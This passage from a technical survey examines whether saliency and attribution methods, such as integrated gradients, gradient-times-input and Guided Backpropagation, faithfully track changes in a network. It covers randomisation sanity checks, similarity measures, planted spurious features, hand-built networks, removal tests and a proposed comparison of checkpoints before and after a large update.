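| Gradient-times-input, second network | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The two gradients have a correlation of exactly zero, but if we ignore the signs, both gradient-times-input maps are identical copies of the image. With the signs included, the maps have a rank correlation of −0.06. The example exaggerates the effect because all the slopes have the same size, but the effect is also clear in real images.

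The evidence for this came from a dispute. An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that trained and random networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of IG, replied in a note. They traced the similarity to the analysis ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels that score zero because of the baseline.

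With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black. Suppose a share p of the pixels score zero in both maps and the sizes of the remaining scores are unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation between the sizes is then about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

When p is 0.8, this comes to 0.98, so two unrelated networks appear to have almost the same map. Restoring the signs removes the problem, because the black pixels then rank between the negative and the positive scores.

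Sundararajan and Taly also tried leaving out the black pixels while still ignoring the signs. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, but levelled off at around 0.4. To explain the remainder, they multiplied the same images by pairs of unrelated random vectors. The average correlation between the products was 0.424, so almost all the remaining similarity came from the input. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

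Adebayo and colleagues responded to this criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by reporting the correlations both ways, and their signed correlations for IG and gradient-times-input also fell to about zero almost immediately. The two groups therefore agree on the numbers but differ in emphasis. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could accept as legitimate a map from a network trained on random labels. Sundararajan and Taly blame the way people display the maps, but they don't claim to have shown that IG maps are trustworthy.

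### Comparing maps by eye

These results make it risky to judge the effect of a large update by comparing two IG or gradient-times-input maps by eye. Suppose a photograph shows a white cow with brightness 0.9 on dark grass with brightness 0.1. The grass would need gradients nine times as large as the cow's to look equally important. A network could therefore shift most of its sensitivity to the grass while the map still showed a clear outline of the cow.

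The input multiplier can make changes at dark pixels harder to see, but it can't cause changes in the map, because the input is the same before and after the update. Comparing the input gradients, or IG maps without the multiplier, avoids this problem, although IG then loses completeness.

Separate colours for positive and negative scores also help. Both maps should use the same colour scale, because people usually rescale each map to its own largest score, which hides differences in the overall size of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the IG scores approached zero as they randomised the network, but the rescaled images did not show this. Completeness implies that the sum will approach zero if the output for the original label falls towards its value at the baseline.

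The best baseline for a numerical comparison of maps from before and after an update is the similarity between the input multiplied by one random vector and the same input multiplied by another. On handwritten digits, this baseline is an unsigned correlation of 0.42 over the non-black pixels, so a correlation of 0.45 between the two maps would mean that almost nothing of the original map had survived.

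### The choice of task and type of data

A map may also stay unchanged because of the images used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case even a good method would give similar maps for both.

They designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different things. In one, the network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now produced visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. For the paired photographs, the trained network's map focused on the one that determined the label,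 while the random network's map highlighted both.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the weights. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, but the contrast is easy to check because the experimenters knew which object mattered. The maps hardly changed for ordinary photographs with a single central object, so tracking a large update with such photographs still requires a different method. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass it on the new tasks.

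Results for images don't necessarily apply to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without the input multiplier. For Inception, an image classifier, removing the multiplier roughly halved the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original map and the maps from randomised networks. For BERT, a transformer fine-tuned to judge film reviews, both versions changed almost completely when the weights were randomised.

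The difference arises because a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the token's attribution is the sum of their scores. When the weights are random, positive and negative scores tend to cancel, so the multiplier has little effect on the sum. Maps of text are therefore less likely to look stable merely because the input is the same.

The typical rank correlation for BERT was close to zero, but individual results varied more than they did for images. Correlations can average to zero even when each indicates a strong relationship between the maps, as 0.6 and −0.6 do, so a typical value of zero doesn't mean that every map has changed completely. It is safer to report the spread of the correlations as well as their average.

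Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced to estimate how badly the scores predict changes in the output. For IG without the multiplier, infidelity rose from 0.0001 to nearly 18,000 when they randomised Inception down to its middle layers. They suggest that random weights made the network's function less smooth. But infidelity is a squared error, so it also grows if the outputs grow. Multiplying both the output and the map by 10 multiplies infidelity by 100. To compare infidelity before and after a large update, we would first need to adjust for the size of the outputs.

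### How much a faithful map should change

Randomising the upper layers of a network doesn't erase everything it has learned. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that a faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers receive no information about it, so the patch should score zero whether the upper layers are trained or random.

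The parts of the image that activate the lower layers most strongly will also usually dominate the map, even after the upper layers are randomised. Suppose two groups of units of the same size feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. If the more active group makes a positive contribution, the chance that the less active group contributes more is at most about 3 per cent.

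Skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, preserve even more of the network's original output when that layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful attribution map for that network should therefore look much the same as before, and the maps in their study did.

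This argument affects how we read more recent results. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a classifier of crop diseases on 40 images from its four apple classes. The table shows the rank correlation with the original map as more of the network became random:

| Randomised part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier and last five feature blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
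| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* describes SmoothGrad as partly failing the test because low-level image structure determines much of its map. That may be right, but in the first two rows the lower layers still had their learned weights, so some similarity is reasonable. Once the whole network was random, the two methods differed little.

Binder and colleagues' argument doesn't justify a map that doesn't change at all. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of the image network VGG16 and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the SplitLRP maps from before and after. SplitLRP is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer, working back to the input. Random final layers assign the image to an arbitrary class, so an explanation of the class score should have changed somewhere.

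Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a faithfulness test on the original, trained networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how quickly the output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the input gradient, gradient-times-input and IG, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse in the randomisation test.

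These results are compatible if Guided Backpropagation mainly finds the parts of an image that activate the network strongly. In a well-trained network those parts usually matter, so blurring them lowers the output. But the method could keep highlighting them after an update changed how the upper layers use them. Binder and colleagues object that the randomisation test seems unrelated to any practical use of a well-trained network. The test is relevant to one such use, comparing checkpoints, because that requires a map that changes with the weights.

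### Similarity measures that reward noise

The similarity measures are a second problem. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of unrelated random noise have almost the lowest possible SSIM. If both maps run from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, their SSIM is at most about 0.01 with the usual constants. An uninformative method can therefore score better on the test than a faithful one. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps do well on the test.

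They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. The same problem affects measurements of drift across a large update. A noisy method may seem more sensitive to the update simply because its maps are never very similar.

Other measures, such as cosine similarity, can instead overstate how similar two maps are. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer and found a cosine similarity of 0.963 between one attribution method's maps before and after. Yet the rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the image patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative scores typically have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated maps both have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is 0.96. In the same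 test, the cosine similarity for IG was 0.628.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers and measured the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so the measured change is zero if every score only changes sign. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation instead of SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, but it ignores the signs of the scores, which can hide the changes that random weights cause in IG.

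Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two fixes for the weight-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and tested them in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One of them, the smooth version, averages every method's maps over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that learned features in the lower layers can't survive. Using the recommended 50 noisy copies makes the test much slower.

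Averaging made the maps of gradient-based methods considerably more similar to the originals, so noise had indeed made these methods look better on the test. It barely affected Guided Backpropagation. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Averaging also changes what we are testing, because people normally use the gradient map without it.

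The efficient version does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram, calculates the histogram's entropy, and measures how much this rises when the whole network becomes random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Suppose 90 per cent of the original network's scores fall in one bin and 10 per cent in another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the randomised network's scores spread evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, an increase of about 3.3 times the original value. A more faithful method should show a larger rise, since a random network contains no learned pattern to explain.

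This version can't replace a measure of drift, because a histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where they are. If an update swapped the scores of the animal and the grass in the cow example, the histogram would stay the same and the result would be zero.

Hedström and colleagues checked how consistently each version of the test behaved under minor and disruptive changes to the inputs and weights. One of the repaired versions scored best in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, though in one case by only 0.651 to 0.650. The methods' ranks changed greatly between versions. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient version. Every method's maps changed somewhat, so every method passed if the test requires only some change. But in a few settings, a map of random numbers ranked above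 SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or one version of LRP.

### Adding noise to the weights in steps

Large updates leave most of what a network has learned in place, so full randomisation simulates them poorly. Rahman and colleagues proposed a graded test that adds random noise to every weight, increasing it from zero to about the standard deviation of the trained weights. As the noise grows, the probability the network assigns to its original answer should fall to chance, and the similarity between its attribution map and the original map should gradually fall to zero.

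The input gradient and IG both passed. Rahman and colleagues had removed the input multiplier from IG to avoid the effect described above, so the result doesn't cover standard IG maps. The requirement about probabilities is also too strict for a single network. A network with large random weights can assign a very high probability to a wrong answer, and the probabilities need to approach chance only when averaged over many such networks.

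A faithful map can change suddenly. In the two-unit network used earlier, a tiny change in the threshold b could make the input gradient jump, and the gradient was correct both before and after the jump. A sudden change at a low level of noise may therefore mean that a unit has switched on, and isn't by itself evidence against the method.

Scores based on removing features change more smoothly. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows this with a mathematical bound and experiments on randomised networks. The simplest such score is the output with a feature minus the output without it. If an update changes each of these outputs by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.2. Lowering b from 3.3 to 2.7 raises this score for x₂ only from 1 to 1.3, while gradient-times-input rises from 1 to 4.

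*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to a network's weights to improve explanations, averaging the maps from many slightly altered copies to better explain the original. It treats the differences between these maps as error, whereas the graded test treats them as evidence that the attribution method works. Which is right depends on whether the noise changes what the network does, so a graded test should report the change in the outputs at each noise level. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, also describes its weight test in terms of added noise and notes that this noise may change the network's prediction.

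### How an update differs from noise

To imitate a particular update, we could add noise that moves the weights the same distance. Noise with a standard deviation of s on each of n weights has a length of about s√n. In a network with ten million weights, an update of length 3.2 therefore corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001 on each weight.

Unlike random noise, an update has a direction that depends on the training data. For small steps, the change in an output is the length of the step, times the length of the output's parameter gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the step follows that gradient exactly, and typically about 0.0003 if the step is random noise in ten million dimensions. A real update falls in between, because it follows the loss on a whole batch and the optimiser may rescale it. Noise of the same length will therefore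 usually change the outputs much less than the update did.

We could increase the noise until it changed the outputs as much as the update did, but it would then move the weights much further and disturb many that the update barely changed.

Training also continues after a large update, and the loss often recovers. In the earlier two-feature example, the network relied mainly on the grass after the catapult but fitted the training photograph as well as before. Random noise is very unlikely to produce another set of weights that works equally well. The graded test therefore shows how a map changes as a network breaks, but after a recovery we want to know whether the map has changed to show the different features that a working network now relies on.

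A closer imitation would use the update itself. Given the weights w and w′ from immediately before and after it, we could compute maps at

w + α(w′ − w)

for values of α from 0 to 1. This would show whether the map changed steadily or jumped at one point, and whether the outputs changed with it. As a control, we could shuffle the entries of w′ − w within each layer and repeat the calculation. The shuffled step would have the same length in every layer but would no longer follow the training data. If both steps changed the map equally, its movement might reflect only the size of the update.

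### Sensitive maps can still be wrong

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Adebayo and colleagues' weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a faulty program might flip every gradient map from left to right before displaying it. Rank correlation compares two maps pixel by pixel, so flipping both leaves it unchanged. The flipped maps would pass both tests with the same correlations as the correct ones, even though the scores for a cow on the left of the photograph would appear on the right.

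Full randomisation can also be an easy test to pass. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to Aurora, a large weather model. Once the randomisation reached the layers that receive the input, the IG maps became almost constant and the plain gradient scores nearly vanished. This confirms that the maps depend on what Aurora has learned, but a map could pass this test and still fail to reflect much subtler changes, such as a shift from one useful feature to another.

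Comparisons with random networks remain valuable because even this minimum is not guaranteed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* made this comparison for sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, the standard quality scores were similar for trained and random models. So those scores could stay high even after an update destroyed much of what a model had learned.

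An attribution method that passes is at least sensitive to changes in the weights, but its maps may still be wrong. If a large update moved a network's reliance from the animal to the grass, the flipped map would change when the update happened but still put the new scores in the wrong place.

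## Tests against features known to matter

We would notice a flipped map immediately if we knew where the high scores belonged, but for most networks we don't. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered would not need to estimate their importance.

Researchers can check an attribution map against features they know matter to the network. To identify such features, they can plant one in the training data and confirm that the network relies on it, build a network whose computation they know, or remove features and measure the effect. These experiments have used ordinary training or hand-set weights, and none isolates the effect of a large gradient update.

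### Planting a background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then got 97 per cent right on skies and forests with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background. An attribution map is easier to check here than in Colored MNIST, where the colour and the digit share the same pixels, because the background has pixels of its own.

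They used SSIM to compare each method's maps with two reference maps. The first puts all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. The second weights the first by the method's own map of the background without an animal. These are some of the average similarities over 190 images:

| Method | All attribution on the background | Weighted by the method's own background map |
|---|---|---|
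| Input gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| IG | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

VarGrad, which measures how much the input gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, scores best of all the methods on one reference and nearly worst on the other. The second reference is the weaker check because it comes from the method under test. An edge detector would trace the same bamboo stems with or without the dog, so it would probably score well too.

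The experiment does not fully justify the first reference. The 97 per cent result shows that the network can answer from the background alone, but it might also use the animal when there is one. Testing it on photographs of birds in bamboo would show which feature it relies on when the two conflict.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. With input gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for an ordinary network and 2 for one that relied on a planted background. With IG, it was 3 for both.

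### When nobody knows what to look for

The testers had maps of images that contained the planted background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the spurious feature is. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and in each dataset they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class.

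To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that the network then assigned to the class the feature marked. This share was above 85 per cent for the networks they called "spurious". For the "normal" networks used as a comparison, it was below 10 per cent for every planted feature. This is a stronger check than the one with empty backgrounds because it measures how the classification changes when only the planted feature changes.

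The next table shows how similar IG maps are to a reference map that highlights only the planted feature. The figures for the blur come from the longer version of the 2022 paper.

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Network ignores the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Network relies on the blur | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

For the dogs, the IG maps matched the tag almost as well when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. If an update made a network start using the tag, its IG map might therefore hardly change. The input multiplier can't be the only cause, because the plain input gradient has the same problem. The gradient's similarity to the reference was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it.

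The blur was hard to find in the maps even for someone who knew about it. A tag has an outline, so high scores on it are easy to recognise, but a blur changes pixels all over the background, where there are also grass, floors and furniture. High scores there could mean that the network uses either the blur or the scene.

The search is harder for a user who does not know the feature, because they have to inspect an image that contains it, compute the map for the class it marks, and recognise the highlighted region as a problem. If 2 per cent of the images have a tag, someone who inspects 20 random maps has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no tag. When an image has no tag, the map cannot highlight one, so the user would have to notice something else odd about the map.

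Adebayo and colleagues tested this last possibility by comparing maps from spurious and normal networks on images without the planted feature. For IG and the tag, the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But that difference would be a useful warning only if maps from two normal networks were much more similar, and Woerl and colleagues' results suggest that they may not be.

In a second user study, with 200 participants, the researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious features. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a spurious network a median rating of 3 in both groups, while those who saw no explanation gave it a median of 4. The maps therefore made people slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been told about the spurious features and used a method that tests for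 a concept the user names in advance.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps may contain useful information that people can't see. They trained 200 networks on images of simple shapes, 100 with a planted feature and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier to tell from one map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on maps from networks it had not seen, where guessing would get 50 per cent right.

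For images from the marked class that did not contain the planted feature, the classifier was right 84 per cent of the time when the feature was a small square, 90 per cent when it was a stripe and 86 per cent when it was noise. The maps therefore differed consistently between networks that relied on the feature and networks that didn't, even when the feature was absent from the image. However, the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled, and an engineer who doesn't know the feature can't produce those labels.

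Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the use of SSIM. In a synthetic test, they found a similarity of 0.965 between maps of pure noise and the correct answer, whereas Binder and colleagues found that noise has almost the lowest possible SSIM. SSIM depends on the scale of the attribution scores. If they are all tiny compared with the constants in the SSIM formula, the result is close to 1 for any two maps. Maps from before and after a large update therefore need rescaling before an SSIM comparison.

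### Networks with weights set by hand

When researchers plant a feature, they know one thing that the trained network uses, but it may use others too. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by setting the weights themselves. They built 14 graph neural networks, which pass signals along the bonds between atoms. Each network detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, and their builders know which atoms each answer depends on.

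The main test is whether a map ranks every atom in the group above every atom outside it. The ranking score is 1 if it does, and 0.5 if the map gives every atom the same score. Matuszek and colleagues gave each network two alternative final steps that lead to the same classifications. One has an output that can grow without limit, and the other outputs exactly 0 or 1 for real molecules.

With the unlimited output, the input gradient, gradient-times-input and IG all averaged about 0.97. With the 0-or-1 output, the input gradient and gradient-times-input fell to 0.5 because the output is flat at a real molecule, so every gradient is zero. IG rose to 0.999 because it averages gradients along a line from the baseline to the molecule, and that line crosses the region where the output goes from 0 to 1. For 11 of the 14 groups, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested.

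The exceptions show how IG can go wrong in a network that works perfectly. One group contains a nitrogen atom, and the network has a unit that responds when the nitrogen has four carbon neighbours. Let α be the fraction of the way from the baseline, where every input is zero, to the real molecule. Each neighbour's signal is the product of three inputs, for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond between them, so it equals α³. The unit adds up the four signals and subtracts 3:

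ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is zero until α reaches about 0.91, then 0.43 when α is 0.95, and 1 at the real molecule. In the example that Matuszek and colleagues trace, one of the four carbons doesn't belong to the group. Once the unit is active, a small increase in that carbon's input raises the unit's activation. Three more units pass this increase on to the output, each with its own threshold and slope. The slopes multiply, so the input gradient spikes sharply, starting when α is about 0.96 and peaking near 0.98.

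IG adds this spike to the carbon's score and ranks it above two atoms that do belong to the group. Yet the network's output is the same whether the carbon is present or absent. The carbon affects the output only when it is partly present, which never happens in a real molecule. IG ranked at least one atom wrongly in 173 of the 1,137 molecules tested for this group, or about 15 per cent.

This spike occurs along IG's line through the inputs while the weights stay fixed, so it is unrelated to a loss spike during training. But another of the experiments suggests that an update could create the conditions for a spike like this.

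Matuszek and colleagues built a second network for the aldehyde group (a carbon attached to one hydrogen and double-bonded to an oxygen). They added layers that only pass signals along and mix in an almost uninformative signal from each atom's neighbours. Both networks make the same predictions for real molecules. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules tested with the original network, but in only 7.6 per cent with the new one.

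The two networks differ on the partly present atoms along IG's line, so Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that identical functions receive identical maps still holds. A large update could likewise make an IG map less accurate without changing any prediction on real data. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the update at several points along the line could detect this, whereas comparing them only at the original inputs would not.

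Matuszek and colleagues caution that their networks show only what can happen and don't establish how often it happens in trained networks. They also built a network with a more conventional design, which detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. On this network, IG averaged only 0.71 and did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. This is partly because the network represents oxygen as a row of zeros, identical to the baseline, so IG always gives oxygen a score of zero.

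### Removing features

Removal tests apply to any trained network. In a deletion test, we replace the highest-scoring pixels with an uninformative value, such as the average colour, and measure how far the output or the accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the map highlights pixels the network relies on.

The altered images pose a problem because they look unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50, which classifies 76.7 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

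A large update could change how a network responds to images with deleted pixels without changing which features it relies on. Deleting random pixels controls for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the tenth of the pixels ranked highest by the map lowers the output by 0.5 before an update and by 0.7 after it, while deleting a random tenth lowers it by 0.1 before and 0.3 after. The map's advantage over random deletion is 0.4 both times, so the larger drop after the update comes from the network's greater sensitivity to missing pixels rather than from a better map.

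Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces each image's highest-scoring pixels, and trains new networks from random weights on the altered images. The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the attribution method scores. By this measure, the input gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did much better.

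A better ROAR score doesn't necessarily mean a map contains more information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

This is probably because blurring gathers the deleted pixels into patches, from which a new network can't recover the missing detail. Song and colleagues deleted half of the pixels in photographs of birds, choosing them without using the network. New networks were 71 per cent accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent accurate when they formed a random rectangle.

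Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another fault in ROAR. It deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain. These pixels count against the class in question, often because they are even stronger evidence for a similar class. They can still carry a lot of information about the right answer, and a new network can learn to use it, so ROAR gives the map a worse score because of pixels it never deleted.

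Their alternative keeps the highest-scoring pixels and deletes the rest, so that higher accuracy means a better map. To save time and stay closer to the original network, they also freeze all its layers except the last and retrain only that one. A companion test deletes pixels in order of the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. If a map separates important pixels from unimportant ones, accuracy should stay high in the first test and fall quickly in the second. This table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, where larger is better:

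| Dataset and network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple convolutional | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues expected IG to do better on theoretical grounds, so they treat its lead on the first three datasets as evidence that their tests work. This is partly circular, because such tests are meant to find out whether IG is better. Cai and colleagues also fill the deleted pixels with IG's baseline value, which may favour IG.

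IG's poor result on the Swin transformer is more informative because it was unexpected. One proposed explanation is that effects can cancel along the line from the baseline to the input. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the two features are equal at every point on the line, so both IG scores are zero. Yet setting either feature to zero on its own raises the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to move points off the line raised the transformer's result from 3.3 to 30.1.

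### Why retraining can't judge a checkpoint

ROAR is unsuitable for finding out what a large update did, because the new networks start from random weights and never go through the update. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate isn't the one the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features, whereas a deletion test measures one particular network.

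In the cow example, the animal and the grass predict the label equally well in the training photographs. Suppose an update makes the network rely on the grass instead of the animal, and the map correctly shows the change. ROAR would delete the animal before the update and the grass after it, and each time the new networks would learn to use the one that remained. Accuracy would stay high, so both correct maps would get bad scores, and a map that wrongly stayed on the animal after the update would score no worse.

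Retraining only the last layer, as Cai and colleagues suggest, preserves more of the checkpoint but can still erase the change we want to study. Suppose one unit in the last hidden layer detects the animal and another detects the grass, and the update changes their output weights from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. Retraining the last layer replaces these weights, so the two checkpoints become the same network.

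A deletion test without retraining is more relevant here, even though it produces images unlike those the network was trained on. We can reduce this difference by replacing the feature with a realistic alternative instead of a grey patch.

### Swapping the grass for sand

Suppose we have checkpoints from immediately before and after a large update, and a photograph of a cow on grass. We make a copy with the same cow on sand and run both versions through both checkpoints. The drop in the cow score when sand replaces grass measures how much the network relies on the grass. We can compare this with the grass's share of the attribution in the original photograph, using the absolute values of the scores. All the numbers in this table are invented:

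| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cow score on grass | 10 | 10 |
| Cow score on sand | 8 | 3 |
| Drop, as a share of the score on grass | 20% | 70% |
| Share of attribution on grass, map A | 25% | 68% |
| Share of attribution on grass, map B | 25% | 27% |

The score for the original photograph doesn't change, but the swap shows that the network's reliance on grass rose by 50 percentage points. Map A's share rose by 43 points, close to the change in the network. Map B's share rose by only 2 points, so someone using map B would conclude that the network still relied mainly on the animal.

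The map can also fail in the opposite way, by changing without a matching change in how much the grass contributes. This would happen if the cow on sand still scored 8 after the update but the grass's share of the attribution rose from 25 to 68 per cent. With gradient-times-input, a unit that had just switched on could cause this, as in the two-unit network.

One photograph isn't enough, because the network may respond to something particular about that patch of sand. With a few hundred photographs, we could check whether the attribution share changes most in those where the drop changes most. The same measurements during ordinary training would show how closely the map normally follows changes in the network.

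The editing also needs a control, such as replacing the grass with different grass using the same software. If this lowers the cow score by 0.5 at both checkpoints, editing alone has little effect. If it lowers the score by 4 after the update, editing alone may account for more than half of the drop of 7 in the table, and the evidence against map B is much weaker.

Even a good map need not match the drop exactly. Suppose the network changes from ReLU(x₁), which uses only the animal, to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which needs both the animal and the grass. At (1, 1) the output is 1 before and after the update. Removing the grass has no effect before the update but lowers the output to 0 after it, so the drop rises from 0 to 100 per cent. The IG scores change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the grass's share rises only to 50 per cent. IG divides the output of 1 between two features that are both essential,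 so we should expect the grass's score to move in the right direction but by less than the drop.

This check covers only the features we think to swap. If the update led the network to rely on a photographer's watermark in the corner, the watermark would be in both versions of the photograph, and the swap would not reveal it. Replacing both the cow and the grass would partly guard against this, because if the cow score stayed high, the network would have to be using something else.
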